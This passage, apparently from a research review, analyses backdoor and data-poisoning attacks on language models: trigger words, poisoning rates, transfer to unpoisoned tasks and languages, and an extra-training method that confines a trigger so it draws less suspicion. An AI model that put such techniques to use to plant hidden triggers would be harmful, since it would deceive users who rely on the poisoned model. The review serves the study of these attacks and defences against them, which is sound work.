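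These results look much better than GPT-J's translation scores, but differences in training and testing make a small measured loss more likely. *PoisonForge* used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* used cautious training settings to limit forgetting. Multiple-choice tests also often compare the probabilities of a few possible answers, so they can miss damage to longer outputs.

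MT-Bench tests longer outputs by having a language model grade answers to open-ended questions on a scale from 1 to 10. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, used it on four chat models with a backdoor that makes them comply with harmful requests when their own previous answer contains a trigger word. The middle columns show scores for the trigger "dormant" at three poisoning rates, and the last column averages the change over those rates and two other triggers.

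| Model | Baseline | 5% | 10% | 20% | Average change, nine versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 5.20 | 5.28 | 4.80 | 5.04 | −0.19 |
| Mistral | 4.96 | 4.86 | 4.53 | 4.93 | −0.13 |
| Gemma | 4.51 | 4.48 | 4.12 | 4.18 | −0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.76 | 6.71 | 6.64 | 6.58 | −0.20 |

In tests by Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 30 of the 36 backdoored versions scored below their baseline, though the 36 comparisons are not independent because each model has only one baseline score. Gemma's score fell the most, by 17% to 3.76, with the trigger "recessive" at a poisoning rate of 20%. The researchers describe the loss as minimal, which is fair for the trigger "dormant" at a rate of 5% but less so for the larger drops.

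Averaged over all models and triggers, the loss was 0.12 points at a poisoning rate of 5% and about 0.3 at both 10% and 20%. These figures do not isolate the effect of poison, because raising the rate also reduced the number of ordinary conversations in training. Each training set had 1,000 examples, and every poisoned example came with a matching one in which the model refused the harmful request, so going from 5% to 20% cut ordinary conversations from 900 to 600. The paper also does not describe its baselines as fine-tuned on clean data, so forgetting during fine-tuning could account for some or all of the loss.

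### Comparisons with clean fine-tuning

*ToxScreen* (2026) compared backdoored models with matched models fine-tuned on clean data. The four benchmarks were ARC, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. For every type of attack, the backdoored model's average accuracy was within about 2.5% of the clean model's.

TruthfulQA scores changed more than the average across the four benchmarks. Backdoors that steer the model's opinions or its treatment of particular people or organizations raised TruthfulQA scores by up to 10%, while backdoors that cause refusals lowered them. A 10-point change on one of four benchmarks moves the average by only 2.5 points. The control had received matched fine-tuning, so ordinary forgetting is less likely to explain these changes than the losses in the studies above.

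In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, the clean control lost more ability than the poisoned model did. The team suspects that choosing the harmless examples more carefully would have prevented the loss. Poisoning during pretraining avoids the forgetting that a separate round of backdoor training can cause, and Hu and colleagues found that their clean and poisoned models had similar capabilities at every stage.

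*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) has the closest test to Kandpal and colleagues' translation experiment. The study poisoned models to make them reveal proprietary training data, then used BLEU to compare their ordinary outputs with reference answers. The baseline was the same fine-tuning without poison. These are the results on a set of mathematics problems, with the poison delivered either through directly submitted training examples or through conversations with a hosted model.

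| Model | BLEU, fine-tuned without poison | Change, direct submission | Change, hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.4 | −2.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.9 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.1 | −2.3 | −2.7 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 34.6 | +0.1 | −0.2 |

The Qwen models lost at most about 8% of their baseline score in mathematics, compared with 28% to 59% for GPT-J in translation. Perplexity changed by at most 0.01 in the eight Qwen comparisons, so these models may have worded or laid out their solutions differently without getting worse at mathematics. They had also been fine-tuned to solve mathematics problems, whereas translation was unrelated to GPT-J's fine-tuning. The small losses suggest that poison accounts for little of GPT-J's decline, but confirming this would require testing a GPT-J model fine-tuned on the same tasks without poison.

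## What does the trigger do after the model is fine-tuned for a different task?

The trigger often still affects a model after fine-tuning for a different task. In the clearest cases, the model gives almost every text that contains the trigger the same label, whatever the text is about. But the size of the effect varies widely between models, and an attacker can remove most of it with extra training.

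### From American to Swedish traffic signs

Gu and colleagues tested this in 2017 with one of their American traffic-sign networks, whose backdoor made it misread signs with a sticker. In their scenario, a user adapts the network to Swedish signs, which come in five categories instead of three. The user keeps the early layers, which extract visual features, and trains the last three layers from scratch on clean Swedish images. As a control, the team did the same with a clean American network. This table gives accuracy on Swedish signs.

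| Original American network | Without sticker | With sticker | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 72.7% | 70.2% | −2.5 |
| Backdoored | 74.9% | 61.6% | −13.3 |

The sticker also lowered the clean network's accuracy by 2.5 points, so the backdoor accounts for 10.8 points of the backdoored network's 13.3-point drop. On warning signs, the clean network's accuracy fell by 17.3 points and the backdoored network's by 22.6, so most of the drop came from the sticker itself and the backdoor added only 5.3 points.

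The backdoor survived because the user kept the layers that detect the sticker. The last of those layers contains groups of neurons that are active only when the sticker is present, and the same neurons fired on Swedish signs with the sticker. Training the later layers can change how the network uses that signal but doesn't remove it.

Gu and colleagues also report a larger drop in accuracy, 25%, for a version of the network in which they amplified these neurons. That version correctly classified 45.1% of signs with stickers, about 25 points below the clean network's 70.2%. It was also less accurate than the clean network on signs without stickers, at 68.3%. The sticker therefore lowers the amplified network's accuracy by 23.2 points, or 20.7 after subtracting the sticker's effect on the clean network.

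Both tasks involve recognizing traffic signs, and the attacker wanted the sticker to cause errors in both. In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang and colleagues study unrelated tasks, for which the attacker has no plan. They treat effects on these tasks as a problem for the attacker because strange answers could make a user suspicious.

### Moving a backdoored language model to a new task

The main experiment follows the scenario at the start of the report. The attacker trains the whole model on the target task at a poisoning rate of 1%, removes the output layer, and publishes the rest. A user then adds a new output layer and trains only that layer, on clean data for a different task. The testers run the user's test set through the model twice, once unchanged and once with the trigger replacing the first word of each text, and compare how often the model predicts each label.

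Zhang and colleagues did this with versions of BERT, BART, GPT-2 and T5 that had 110 to 220 million parameters. The target task was either judging IMDb film reviews or sorting AG News articles into four topics, and the trigger was "Trump", "Bolshevik" or "Twitter". Each backdoor worked on nearly every triggered input of its target task and had little effect on clean accuracy.

The user's task was one of four. Three were always the same: DBPedia (encyclopedia articles), CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) and MGB (labelling text as male, female or gender-neutral). The fourth was either the review task or the news task, whichever the attacker had not targeted.

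### KL divergence

Apart from the first word, the two versions of the test set are identical. A model that ignored both the trigger and the missing word would therefore use each label equally often on both. Zhang and colleagues measure the difference with KL divergence, applied here to the shares of texts that receive each label and not to the probabilities for a single text:

KL divergence = Σ P(label) × ln[P(label) ÷ Q(label)]

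P is the share of triggered texts that receive a label, and Q is the share of clean texts that receive it.

In one experiment, they put a backdoor for film reviews into OPT-1.3B, an open language model with 1.3 billion parameters, then fine-tuned it to decide whether a tweet is about a real disaster. The model gave each of the two labels to 50.0% of tweets without the trigger, but gave one label to 98.8% of tweets with it.

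KL divergence = 0.988 × ln(0.988 ÷ 0.500) + 0.012 × ln(0.012 ÷ 0.500)

= 0.673 − 0.045

= 0.628

How large a shift 0.628 represents depends on the task. In a complete collapse, where every triggered text gets the same label, the KL divergence is ln(1 ÷ q), where q is that label's share of the clean outputs. With two equally common labels, that is 0.69, so 0.628 is close to a complete collapse. With 14 equally common labels, it is 2.64, so 0.628 would be a much milder shift.

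One label's share rose by 48.8 percentage points, so the trigger must have changed the model's label for at least 48.8% of the tweets. This minimum is easier to interpret than KL divergence, and a tester can calculate it from the same data.

### Collapse into one label

This table shows the KL divergence for BERT with a backdoor for film reviews and the trigger "Trump".

| User's task | Number of labels | Attacker's label "positive" | Attacker's label "negative" |
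|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 1.14 | 1.48 |
| MGB | 3 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| CoLA | 2 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| DBPedia | 14 | 0.96 | 2.79 |

The most extreme result is on DBPedia with the attacker's label "negative", where the trigger raised the share of articles the model labelled "Animal" from 6.09% to 99.88%. The test set has 1,000 articles in each of the 14 categories, so the model could have been right on only about 7% of the triggered articles. With the attacker's label "positive", the trigger raised the share labelled "Album" from 19.24% to 80.84%.

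On CoLA, most triggered sentences were labeled "acceptable" when the attacker's label was "positive", and "unacceptable" when it was "negative". On MGB, most triggered texts were labeled "female" with either attacker label.

Zhang and colleagues tested a news-topic backdoor with the trigger word at the start, in the middle or at the end of the text, using the same position in training and testing. Every position produced an effect, though its size varied.

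### Backdoors that barely spread

Some backdoors had almost no effect on the user's task. BART with the trigger "Trump" and the label "positive" had a KL divergence of only 0.034 on DBPedia, even though the trigger worked on 99.96% of film reviews. With the label "negative", BART's KL divergence was 1.68, and 70.9% of triggered articles were classified as "Written Work". T5 had a similar gap, with 0.35 for "positive" and 3.80 for "negative".

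Zhang and colleagues note that the effects are sometimes weak but don't explain why the attacker's label matters so much. BART and T5 may represent a triggered text much like an ordinary positive one, which would preserve most of the information about its subject. Comparing the representations of triggered texts with those of ordinary positive reviews would test this.

A KL divergence of 0.034 is also a larger change than it may sound, since the label shares imply that the trigger changed the label of at least 8% of the articles. The largest increase was for "Office Holder", from 7.2% to 12.2%. The trigger was a politician's name, so a clean model might have made the same change.

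### No target label, and images

A backdoor can carry over to other tasks even in an untargeted attack, where the trigger only has to make the model predict any wrong label. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on AG News, giving the poisoned articles randomly chosen wrong labels. Its accuracy was 92.2% on clean articles and 2.1% on triggered ones. They then fine-tuned it for three other tasks.

| User's task | Label shares without trigger | Label shares with trigger | KL divergence | Answers changed, at least |
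|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 51.8%, 48.2% | 99.3%, 0.7% | 0.617 | 47.5% |
| MGB | 45.9%, 38.6%, 15.5% | 27.2%, 25.3%, 47.5% | 0.283 | 32.0% |
| CoLA | 62.5%, 37.5% | 31.4%, 68.6% | 0.198 | 31.1% |

The model gave almost all film reviews containing the trigger the same label, although the poisoned news articles had no common label. Poisoned data therefore does not need consistent labels to make outputs on another task collapse into one label. The outputs shifted less on the other two tasks.

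The team also backdoored an image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and fine-tuned it on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. With the trigger present, the share of images that the network classified as 9 rose from 4.2% to 42.9%, and it almost never predicted 0, 4 or 6. The KL divergence was 1.05. Predictions shifted strongly toward 9 but did not collapse onto it, since 1, 2, 3 and 7 each still made up about 10% to 15% of the total. Adding a pattern to a small image of a digit could also make a clean network misread it, as happened with the stickers on warning signs.

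### Why triggered texts end up together

The user's new output layer receives a representation of the text, which is a long list of numbers calculated by the pretrained part of the model. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT model with a news-topic backdoor for IMDb, MGB and CoLA, then plotted its representations using t-SNE, a method for drawing data with many dimensions on a flat page. In all three tasks, the triggered and clean texts formed separate clusters.

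A simplified model shows how this can produce a collapse. Suppose the trigger adds the same shift to every representation. The new output layer multiplies the representation by a set of weights for each label, and the highest score wins:

Score with trigger = score without trigger + weights for the label × shift

Suppose there are three labels, clean texts score between −4 and 4 on each, and the shift adds 1, 12 and 2 to those scores. A triggered text then scores at most 5 on the first label, at least 8 on the second and at most 6 on the third, so it always gets the second label.

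The user's training never corrects the scores that the shift produces, because the user's data contain no triggered texts. The two-feature classifier failed on product reviews for the same reason. Real shifts will vary from text to text, which may be why some collapses are incomplete.

The t-SNE plots fit this explanation but don't establish it. t-SNE does not preserve distances reliably, so the plots show that the two groups differ but not by how much. Every triggered text also begins with the same word, which could separate the groups somewhat even in a clean model. A defence that removed the backdoor lowered the KL divergence, but it also damaged the rest of the model.

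### Does the new label resemble the attacker's label?

The shift might be in a direction along which ordinary texts also vary. For example, if the attacker's label is "Sports", backdoor training could make the model represent triggered texts much like sports articles. A new output layer trained to recognize athletes would then probably label them "Athlete". If ordinary texts hardly vary in that direction, the predicted label would depend largely on the new layer's random starting weights and might be unrelated to sports.

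Zhang and colleagues tested this on four backdoored versions of BERT, one for each AG News topic. The trigger was "Trump", and the user's task was DBPedia classification.

| Attacker's label | Label of most triggered articles | Share without trigger | Share with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | Company | 10.82% | 100.00% |
| Sports | Athlete | 7.98% | 99.99% |
| World | Office Holder | 9.54% | 99.94% |
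| Sci/Tech | Animal | 17.01% | 98.87% |

They see a similarity in meaning in the first two rows but not in the last two, and conclude that similarity is not the root cause. This conclusion is too strong. The last two rows show that similarity doesn't determine every result, but they don't show that it has no influence. With 14 possible labels, two close matches out of four would be a striking coincidence.

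It is also debatable whether the last two rows are exceptions. World news is largely about governments, and an office holder is usually a politician. DBPedia has no category for science or technology, and its articles on animals probably contain more scientific language than most. But such explanations are easy to make up after seeing the results, so a better test is whether the same pairs recur in other models.

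Zhang and colleagues list results for all four types of model with each of two triggers, "Trump" and "Bolshevik". When the attacker's label was "World", seven of the eight models classified nearly all triggered articles as "Office Holder". The eighth, T5 with the trigger "Bolshevik", classified 99.99% as "Village". If random starting weights decided the label, it would be extremely unlikely for seven models to match.

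Other pairs of label and trigger gave less consistent results. With the label "Sci/Tech" and the trigger "Bolshevik", BERT, BART and T5 mostly classified triggered texts as "Animal", but GPT-2 classified 99.73% of them as "Written Work". With "Business" and "Bolshevik", BART classified 99.99% of them as "Plant", which has no obvious link to business. The evidence suggests that the attacker's label often influences how a model classifies triggered texts, but that the type of model and the trigger also matter.

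A more direct test would be to run clean sports and science articles through the user's DBPedia classifier, which wouldn't require anyone to judge which topics are similar. If the classifier labeled most of the sports articles "Athlete" and most of the science articles "Animal", that would support the idea that the model treats triggered texts as ordinary examples of the attacker's topic.

### Would a clean model react to the same word?

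Zhang and colleagues compare each backdoored model's outputs with and without the trigger. They don't report testing a clean model with the trigger word, so readers can't subtract the word's own effect the way they can in the traffic-sign experiment. Either the name "Trump" or the loss of the original first word could affect a clean model. Losing the first word probably matters more in DBPedia than in most texts, because DBPedia articles often begin with the name of their subject.

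The results still contain indirect evidence that the backdoor causes most of the change. The four BERT models above have the same trigger word and test articles and differ only in the attacker's label, yet the triggered articles move to a different category in each model. The word's ordinary meaning cannot explain this. In BART with the label "positive", replacing the first word with "Trump" also changed the outputs only slightly, so the replacement alone does not usually cause a collapse, at least in that model.

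This evidence is not enough when the effects are small or moderate. A clean model could plausibly produce a KL divergence of 0.05 in response to a political name, so without a control, a tester cannot tell how much of such a value is due to the backdoor.

### What the label totals miss

KL divergence depends only on how often each label appears, so it can miss changes that cancel out. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 500 tweets "disaster" and 500 "no disaster". If the trigger reversed every answer, the totals would still be 500 and 500, so the KL divergence would be zero even though accuracy had fallen from 100% to 0%. As with clean accuracy, comparing the answers to each text with and without the trigger would avoid the problem.

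A classifier that barely works can also have a high KL divergence. The divergence can never exceed ln(1 ÷ q), where q is now the share of the rarest label in the clean outputs. TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, has one of the highest values in the study, 2.56, on a task of spotting environmental claims. That value implies that one of the two labels made up at most 7.7% of the clean outputs, or 20 of 260 sentences.

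The test set has 130 sentences of each kind. Even if all 20 of those answers were right, the classifier got at most 150 of the 260 clean sentences right, or 58%. A user would probably have rejected it before the trigger appeared. T5 reached 3.48 on the same task in one configuration, so by the same reasoning its accuracy was at most 53%.

The DBPedia results have a milder version of this problem. Zhang and colleagues describe the clean outputs as nearly uniform, as they should be with equal numbers of articles in each category. But in the BERT model that labelled almost every triggered article "Animal", the clean shares ranged from 1.4% for "Written Work" to 17.4% for "Album". A classifier with those shares can be right on at most 80% of clean articles. The BERT model with the attacker's label "Sci/Tech" never labelled a clean article "Written Work".

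The study reports label shares, not accuracy, for these tasks, so the true figures may be lower than these limits. Forgetting during the attacker's training, with or without poison, may have removed information the user's task needed.

### The frozen encoder

All these results are for users who train only the output layer and keep the rest of the model, often called the encoder, frozen. Zhang and colleagues chose this set-up because many users have limited computing power. A backdoor is also most likely to survive in this set-up, since the user's training cannot change how the encoder responds to the trigger.

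If the user trained all the parameters, the trigger's effect might weaken. It might also persist, because the loss on clean examples without the trigger doesn't directly penalize the model's response to it. The traffic-sign experiment doesn't settle this either, because its user retrained three layers but kept the layers that detected the sticker.

Fine-tuning only an output layer is also less typical of large language models, which people often prompt without further training. Zhang and colleagues exclude this kind of prompting from their study. The OPT-1.3B and TinyLlama results extend the finding to models about ten times the size of BERT, but not to other ways of using such models.

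### Training the model to ignore the trigger elsewhere

Zhang and colleagues also found a way to make backdoors spread less to other tasks. While training the backdoor, they trained the model on several other classification tasks, using inputs that contained the trigger but kept their correct labels. The model learns to ignore the trigger outside the target task.

They then fine-tuned the models for ten tasks that were not part of this training, such as detecting spam and sorting medical documents. The table gives the median KL divergence over the ten tasks for backdoors on film reviews with the trigger "Trump".

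| Model | Attacker's label | Ordinary backdoor | With extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Positive | 0.652 | 0.033 |
| BERT | Negative | 0.743 | 0.026 |
| BART | Positive | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| BART | Negative | 0.740 | 0.001 |
| GPT-2 | Positive | 0.661 | 0.052 |
| GPT-2 | Negative | 0.853 | 0.008 |
| T5 | Positive | 0.074 | 0.005 |
| T5 | Negative | 0.767 | 0.013 |

The median KL divergence fell by at least 90% in every row, and 72 of the 80 individual values were below 0.1 after the extra training. For OPT-1.3B on disaster tweets, the example above, it fell from 0.628 to 0.022. The backdoors still worked on at least 99.5% of triggered film reviews, although GPT-2's clean accuracy fell by up to 4.4 points.

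The method sometimes failed. Across all three triggers, the KL divergence rose in 7 of 240 comparisons for backdoors on film reviews. For backdoors on news topics with the trigger "Trump", it rose in 6 of 160. Most of these increases were small, but not all:

| Backdoor | User's task | Ordinary backdoor | With extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, "Bolshevik", positive | Spam messages | 0.257 | 0.521 |
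| GPT-2, "Bolshevik", positive | Environmental claims | 0.324 | 0.590 |
| GPT-2, "Bolshevik", positive | Tweets about suicide | 0.598 | 0.702 |
| T5, "Trump", World | Disaster tweets | 0.147 | 0.412 |

Three of the four cases come from the same backdoored GPT-2 model, so something may have gone wrong in that training run. In other cases, the value fell but stayed high. For T5 with the attacker's label "Sports", for example, it fell from 1.72 to 1.16 on disaster tweets.

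One explanation, based on the simplified model, is that the extra training teaches the model to keep the trigger from affecting the scores for a handful of tasks. A new task will benefit if it relies on similar features, but may not if it relies on different ones. The study used only text classification tasks for training and testing, so its results don't show whether the method would protect translation or other kinds of text generation.

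Suppressing the trigger on other tasks could also weaken it on tasks that resemble the target. A backdoor for film reviews is meant to survive fine-tuning on SST2, another set of film reviews. After suppression training, its success rate there ranged from 61.5% to 96.1%. On a different set of news articles, a BART backdoor with the label "Sports" worked only 30.9% of the time. Zhang and colleagues don't report comparable rates for backdoors without suppression training, so these results may reflect the change of dataset more than the suppression.

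A follow-up, *Backdoor Complications* (2026), tested three pretrained models and 15 datasets, including attacks on several target tasks at once. It reports that the trigger's effect commonly spreads to other tasks in both single-task and multi-task attacks. It also reports that training on other tasks suppresses the spread to unseen tasks, while the attack still succeeds almost every time. It describes the labels that triggered texts collapse into as arbitrary, which is hard to reconcile with the seven models that turned "World" into "Office Holder".

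Ordinary poisoning therefore often produces a backdoor that spreads to other tasks, but not always. The BART backdoor with the label "positive" worked on nearly every triggered review and hardly spread, even without extra training. Ordinary poisoned data contain only examples of the target task, so training on them doesn't teach a model to confine the trigger to that task. Whether the trigger affects a later task then depends on how the model represents triggered texts and which features the later task uses.

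## Does the trigger carry over to other tasks and languages within one model?

A trigger can carry over to tasks and languages that the attacker never poisoned, even without retraining. It carried over reliably to unrelated tasks only when the attacker had poisoned dozens of tasks. Results across languages range from almost no effect to almost complete success, depending on the model, the trigger and the behaviour the attacker chose.

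### Held-out tasks

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning a model on many tasks with written instructions so that it can also follow instructions for tasks it has never seen. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether a backdoor also generalizes to unseen tasks. They tuned versions of T5 with 770 million to 11 billion parameters on 756 tasks and tested them on 119 others. No task category appeared in both sets, so a model tested on writing titles had never trained on a title-writing task.

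The attacker in this study poisoned a random selection of the training tasks. Each poisoned example contained a trigger phrase, such as "James Bond", and in the more effective version of the attack the phrase also replaced the correct answer. The attacker wanted the trigger to cause errors on every task, so its spread to other tasks was intended, not a side effect. The held-out tasks are auxiliary only in that no poisoned example covered them.

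Without the trigger, the poisoned model scored 47.4 on the held-out tasks, and an unpoisoned model scored 46.24. The difference of about one point is probably due to chance. The scores combine exact matches with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer.

The team replaced names in the test inputs with the trigger but left the reference answers unchanged. Even without poisoning, this makes some right answers count as wrong, and the unpoisoned model's score fell by 8.1 points. The figures in the table exclude that drop. The total number of poisoned examples was 756 throughout, and the ranges cover different training runs.

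| Poisoned training tasks | Fall in score with trigger | Fall beyond the unpoisoned model's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.6 | 2.5 |
| 18 | 8.0 to 43.5 | −0.1 to 35.4 |
| 36 | 42.9 to 46.0 | 34.8 to 37.9 |

The backdoor hardly affected other tasks when two tasks were poisoned. When 36 were poisoned, models lost nearly all of their performance on the other tasks, assuming these models also scored about 47 without the trigger.

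Poisoning trained the models to repeat the trigger phrase, but they rarely did. They often produced a single character or stopped immediately. Their answers averaged 2.0 characters, compared with 27.3 for the unpoisoned model. Counting only repetitions of the phrase would have missed much of the damage.

### Why the number of poisoned tasks matters

When the poison covers only two tasks, the model can learn to fail whenever the trigger appears, or to fail only when it appears in those two tasks. Both rules fit the training data equally well because the data contain no triggered examples from other tasks. With 36 poisoned tasks, the narrow rule needs 36 separate conditions, while the broad rule still needs one.

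A small linear model makes the argument more precise. Suppose a model's tendency to fail on a triggered input has a shared part, w, and a part specific to the task, vₖ. Let s be how strongly the model represents which task it is doing:

Tendency to fail on poisoned task k = w + s × vₖ

Training has to raise this sum to some level C on each of K poisoned tasks. Many combinations of weights would do. Gradient descent, the usual training method, finds the one with the smallest sum of squares if it starts from zero and minimizes squared error, which gives:

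w = C × K ÷ (K + s²)

On an unpoisoned task, only w counts. With an invented value of s = 4, w is 11% of C for two poisoned tasks, 53% for 18 and 69% for 36. If a task breaks down when w passes half of C, poisoning two tasks leaves the others intact and poisoning 36 breaks them. With 18, w is so close to the threshold that small differences between training runs could decide whether the other tasks break down, which would fit the wide range in the table. The range may also be wide because some random selections of 18 tasks were more varied than others.

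The number of poisoned examples per task mattered much less than the number of poisoned tasks. The backdoor spread far better from 36 tasks with 21 poisoned examples each than from two tasks with 378 each. In a separate test, five poisoned examples per task still lowered scores by 38.8 points on average.

The same reasoning explains why Zhang and colleagues could suppress the spread by training on triggered examples from other tasks with their correct labels. These examples directly contradict the broad rule and push w towards zero.

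### Similar tasks need less poison

Wan and colleagues also tried a narrower attack, in which the trigger makes a model judge negative texts as positive. They poisoned five of the ten sentiment or toxicity datasets used for training, then tested on 13 classification tasks not used in training. With 100 mislabelled examples, a 3-billion-parameter model misjudged 92.8% of negative texts that contained the trigger.

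Five poisoned tasks were enough here, probably because all the tasks ask whether a text is good or bad in some way, so a single association between the trigger and "good" can work on all of them. Even within this group, similarity seems to matter. When the team picked the poisoned examples at random, the trigger worked on 83.8% of texts in the unseen sentiment datasets but only 37.7% in the toxicity ones.

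Model size had opposite effects in the two attacks. In the sentiment and toxicity tests, the model with 3 billion parameters was more than twice as likely to misjudge triggered texts as the one with 770 million. In the attack on all tasks, the trigger lowered the smallest model's score by 36.9 points and the largest model's by 25.0. This may be because larger models learn a rare association faster but also distinguish better between tasks. Distinguishing better between tasks would correspond to a larger s in the linear model. But scores varied so much between training runs that the 12-point gap may be due to chance.

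### Translation into unpoisoned languages

In a multilingual translation system, a trigger can carry over from one language pair to another. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation*, trained one model to translate between English, Indonesian, Javanese, Malay, Tagalog and Tamil, in all 30 directions. They poisoned only the data for Malay to Javanese, a pair with relatively little text. The poison made up less than 0.01% of the training data and taught the model to mistranslate particular words, such as "tea" as "coffee".

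They compared three kinds of poison:

- added words: the trigger and the wrong word, inserted into unrelated sentence pairs
- changed translations: sentence pairs that already contained the trigger, with its translation altered
- foreign sentences: Indonesian sentences with altered English translations, filed as Malay and Javanese

The table shows how often translations of sentences with the trigger contained the wrong word, for models trained from scratch.

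| Direction | In common with the poisoned pair | Added words | Changed translations | Foreign sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malay to Javanese | Both languages | 17.7% | 39.8% | 27.4% |
| Indonesian to Javanese | Output language | 22.1% | 34.3% | 16.7% |
| Malay to English | Input language | 4.8% | 3.7% | 15.9% |
| Malay to Indonesian | Input language | 3.1% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| Indonesian to English | Neither | 13.8% | 13.3% | 19.9% |

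The rows for Malay input average results over six trigger words and those for Indonesian input over eight, so small differences between them mean little. But the backdoor clearly carried over best to the other translation direction into Javanese.

Wang, Xu and colleagues emphasize that about 20% of attacks succeeded from Indonesian to English, although they had poisoned neither language. That figure comes from the poison made of foreign sentences, which are themselves in Indonesian and English, so the model had seen the altered translation in those languages under the wrong label. The other two kinds of poison are better evidence of transfer, and their attacks succeeded 13% to 14% of the time.

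The trigger's success rate also depended on the kind of word. These rates come from a second experiment, which used added words and four times as many poisoned sentence pairs.

| Trigger | Malay to Javanese | Indonesian to Javanese | Indonesian to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense word | 90.9% | 49.9% | 10.2% |
| Number, replaced with another | 35.9% | 18.6% | 3.0% |
| Number, with something added | 57.8% | 7.2% | 0.3% |
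| Noun found in Malay and Indonesian | 84.3% | 58.2% | 19.3% |
| Noun found only in Indonesian | – | 39.9% | 32.0% |

The team thinks common words and numbers carry over less often because they appear in much more clean data, which teaches the model their normal translation. This fits the results for numbers and the two kinds of noun, but not for the nonsense word, which has no normal translation and still carried over to English less often than either kind of noun. Adding more poison raised the rates for translation into Javanese but had little effect in the other directions.

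In another experiment, the poisoned language pair was Tamil to Javanese. Attacks succeeded about 90% of the time on that pair and about 62% of the time from Tamil into English or Indonesian, but never from English to Indonesian. Tamil has its own script, so the trigger words could not occur in English text. The backdoor responded to the written trigger words, not to words with the same meaning in other languages.

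### BLEU on clean text

Wang, Xu and colleagues compared each poisoned model with a benign one trained the same way, so these BLEU scores are more informative than most of the translation scores described earlier.

| Model, trained from scratch | Malay to Javanese | Indonesian to English | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 16.0 | 33.7 | 20.6 |
| Added words | 16.1 | 33.6 | 20.7 |
| Changed translations | 16.5 | 33.7 | 20.8 |
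| Foreign sentences | 11.2 | 33.9 | 20.6 |

The foreign sentences lowered the poisoned pair's score by 4.8 points, or 30%, but the average did not change. If the average covers all 30 directions, a loss of 4.8 points in one of them lowers it by only 0.16, and tiny gains in the others can offset that. Models that started from a pretrained translation system showed the same pattern, and their score on the poisoned pair fell from 17.0 to 13.2.

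The team attributes the loss to the large amount of text in the wrong languages. The backdoor itself is probably not the cause, because the other two kinds of poison created working backdoors without any loss. Adding the same Indonesian and English sentences with correct translations would test the team's explanation.

Native speakers also rated 50 translations from English into Malay and 50 into Indonesian, on a scale from 1 to 10.

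| Direction | Model | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Malay | Benign | 7.7 | 6.2 |
| English to Malay | Poisoned | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| English to Indonesian | Benign | 7.4 | 9.0 |
| English to Indonesian | Poisoned | 7.1 | 9.1 |

These ratings are consistent with the BLEU scores but don't test the 4.8-point loss, because the rated model had the added words but not the foreign sentences, and nobody rated the poisoned pair. The test was also small. For example, if individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of each difference is 0.4, which is larger than any difference in the table.

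### Toxicity classification in six languages

Beniwal, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!*, found much less consistent transfer. They fine-tuned Aya Expanse 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B to rate the toxicity of sentences in six languages. In each experiment, they poisoned one language by adding a trigger to neutral sentences and labelling them toxic. The table gives the attack success rate in the poisoned language, followed by the highest rate in any other language. The trigger was "Google", and 4.2% of all the training data was poisoned.

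| Poisoned language | Aya | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 54.0%, 1.6% | 94.6%, 68.2% | 98.0%, 17.2% |
| Spanish | 71.8%, 1.0% | 98.4%, 23.0% | 99.4%, 78.0% |
| German | 94.2%, 3.2% | 99.4%, 8.6% | 98.4%, 1.2% |
| Italian | 53.8%, 0.8% | 71.0%, 0.8% | 99.6%, 19.6% |
| Hindi | 86.4%, 0.8% | 90.0%, 1.6% | 98.2%, 1.8% |
| Portuguese | 97.8%, 1.0% | 99.8%, 92.8% | 99.8%, 59.8% |

In Aya, the trigger worked almost only in the poisoned language. In Llama, a backdoor planted in Portuguese worked on 92.8% of German sentences, but one planted in German worked on only 8.6% of Portuguese sentences. Similarity between the two languages cannot explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions.

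Transfer did not grow steadily with the amount of poison either. With the trigger "cf" in English sentences, Llama gave these results:

| Poisoning rate | English | German | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.8% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| 3.3% | 69.0% | 45.4% | 36.2% |
| 4.2% | 70.8% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

At the lowest poisoning rate, the model had not learned the backdoor even in English, so its absence in other languages is not evidence against transfer. At 3.3%, the backdoor transferred well to two languages, although the paper's caption describes the effect as "not clearly observed". At 4.2%, it worked just as well in English but hardly at all in other languages. Without repeated training runs, it is hard to know whether this difference came from the poisoning rate or from chance.

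The trigger word may matter as much as the model. In an earlier version of the paper, Beniwal and colleagues report that inserting "cf" in English sentences at a 3.3% poisoning rate produced a backdoor that worked on 82.8% to 99.8% of sentences in Gemma's other five languages. With "Google" at a 4.2% rate, the backdoor worked on at most 17.2%.

Clean accuracy fell mainly in the poisoned language, and it fell steeply as the poisoning rate rose. For Aya with the trigger "cf", these are averages over the six choices of poisoned language:

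| Poisoning rate, all data | Poisoning rate, poisoned language | Attack success there | Loss of clean accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 15% | 73.4% | 1.7 points |
| 3.3% | 20% | 74.8% | 5.0 points |
| 4.2% | 25% | 74.6% | 18.1 points |

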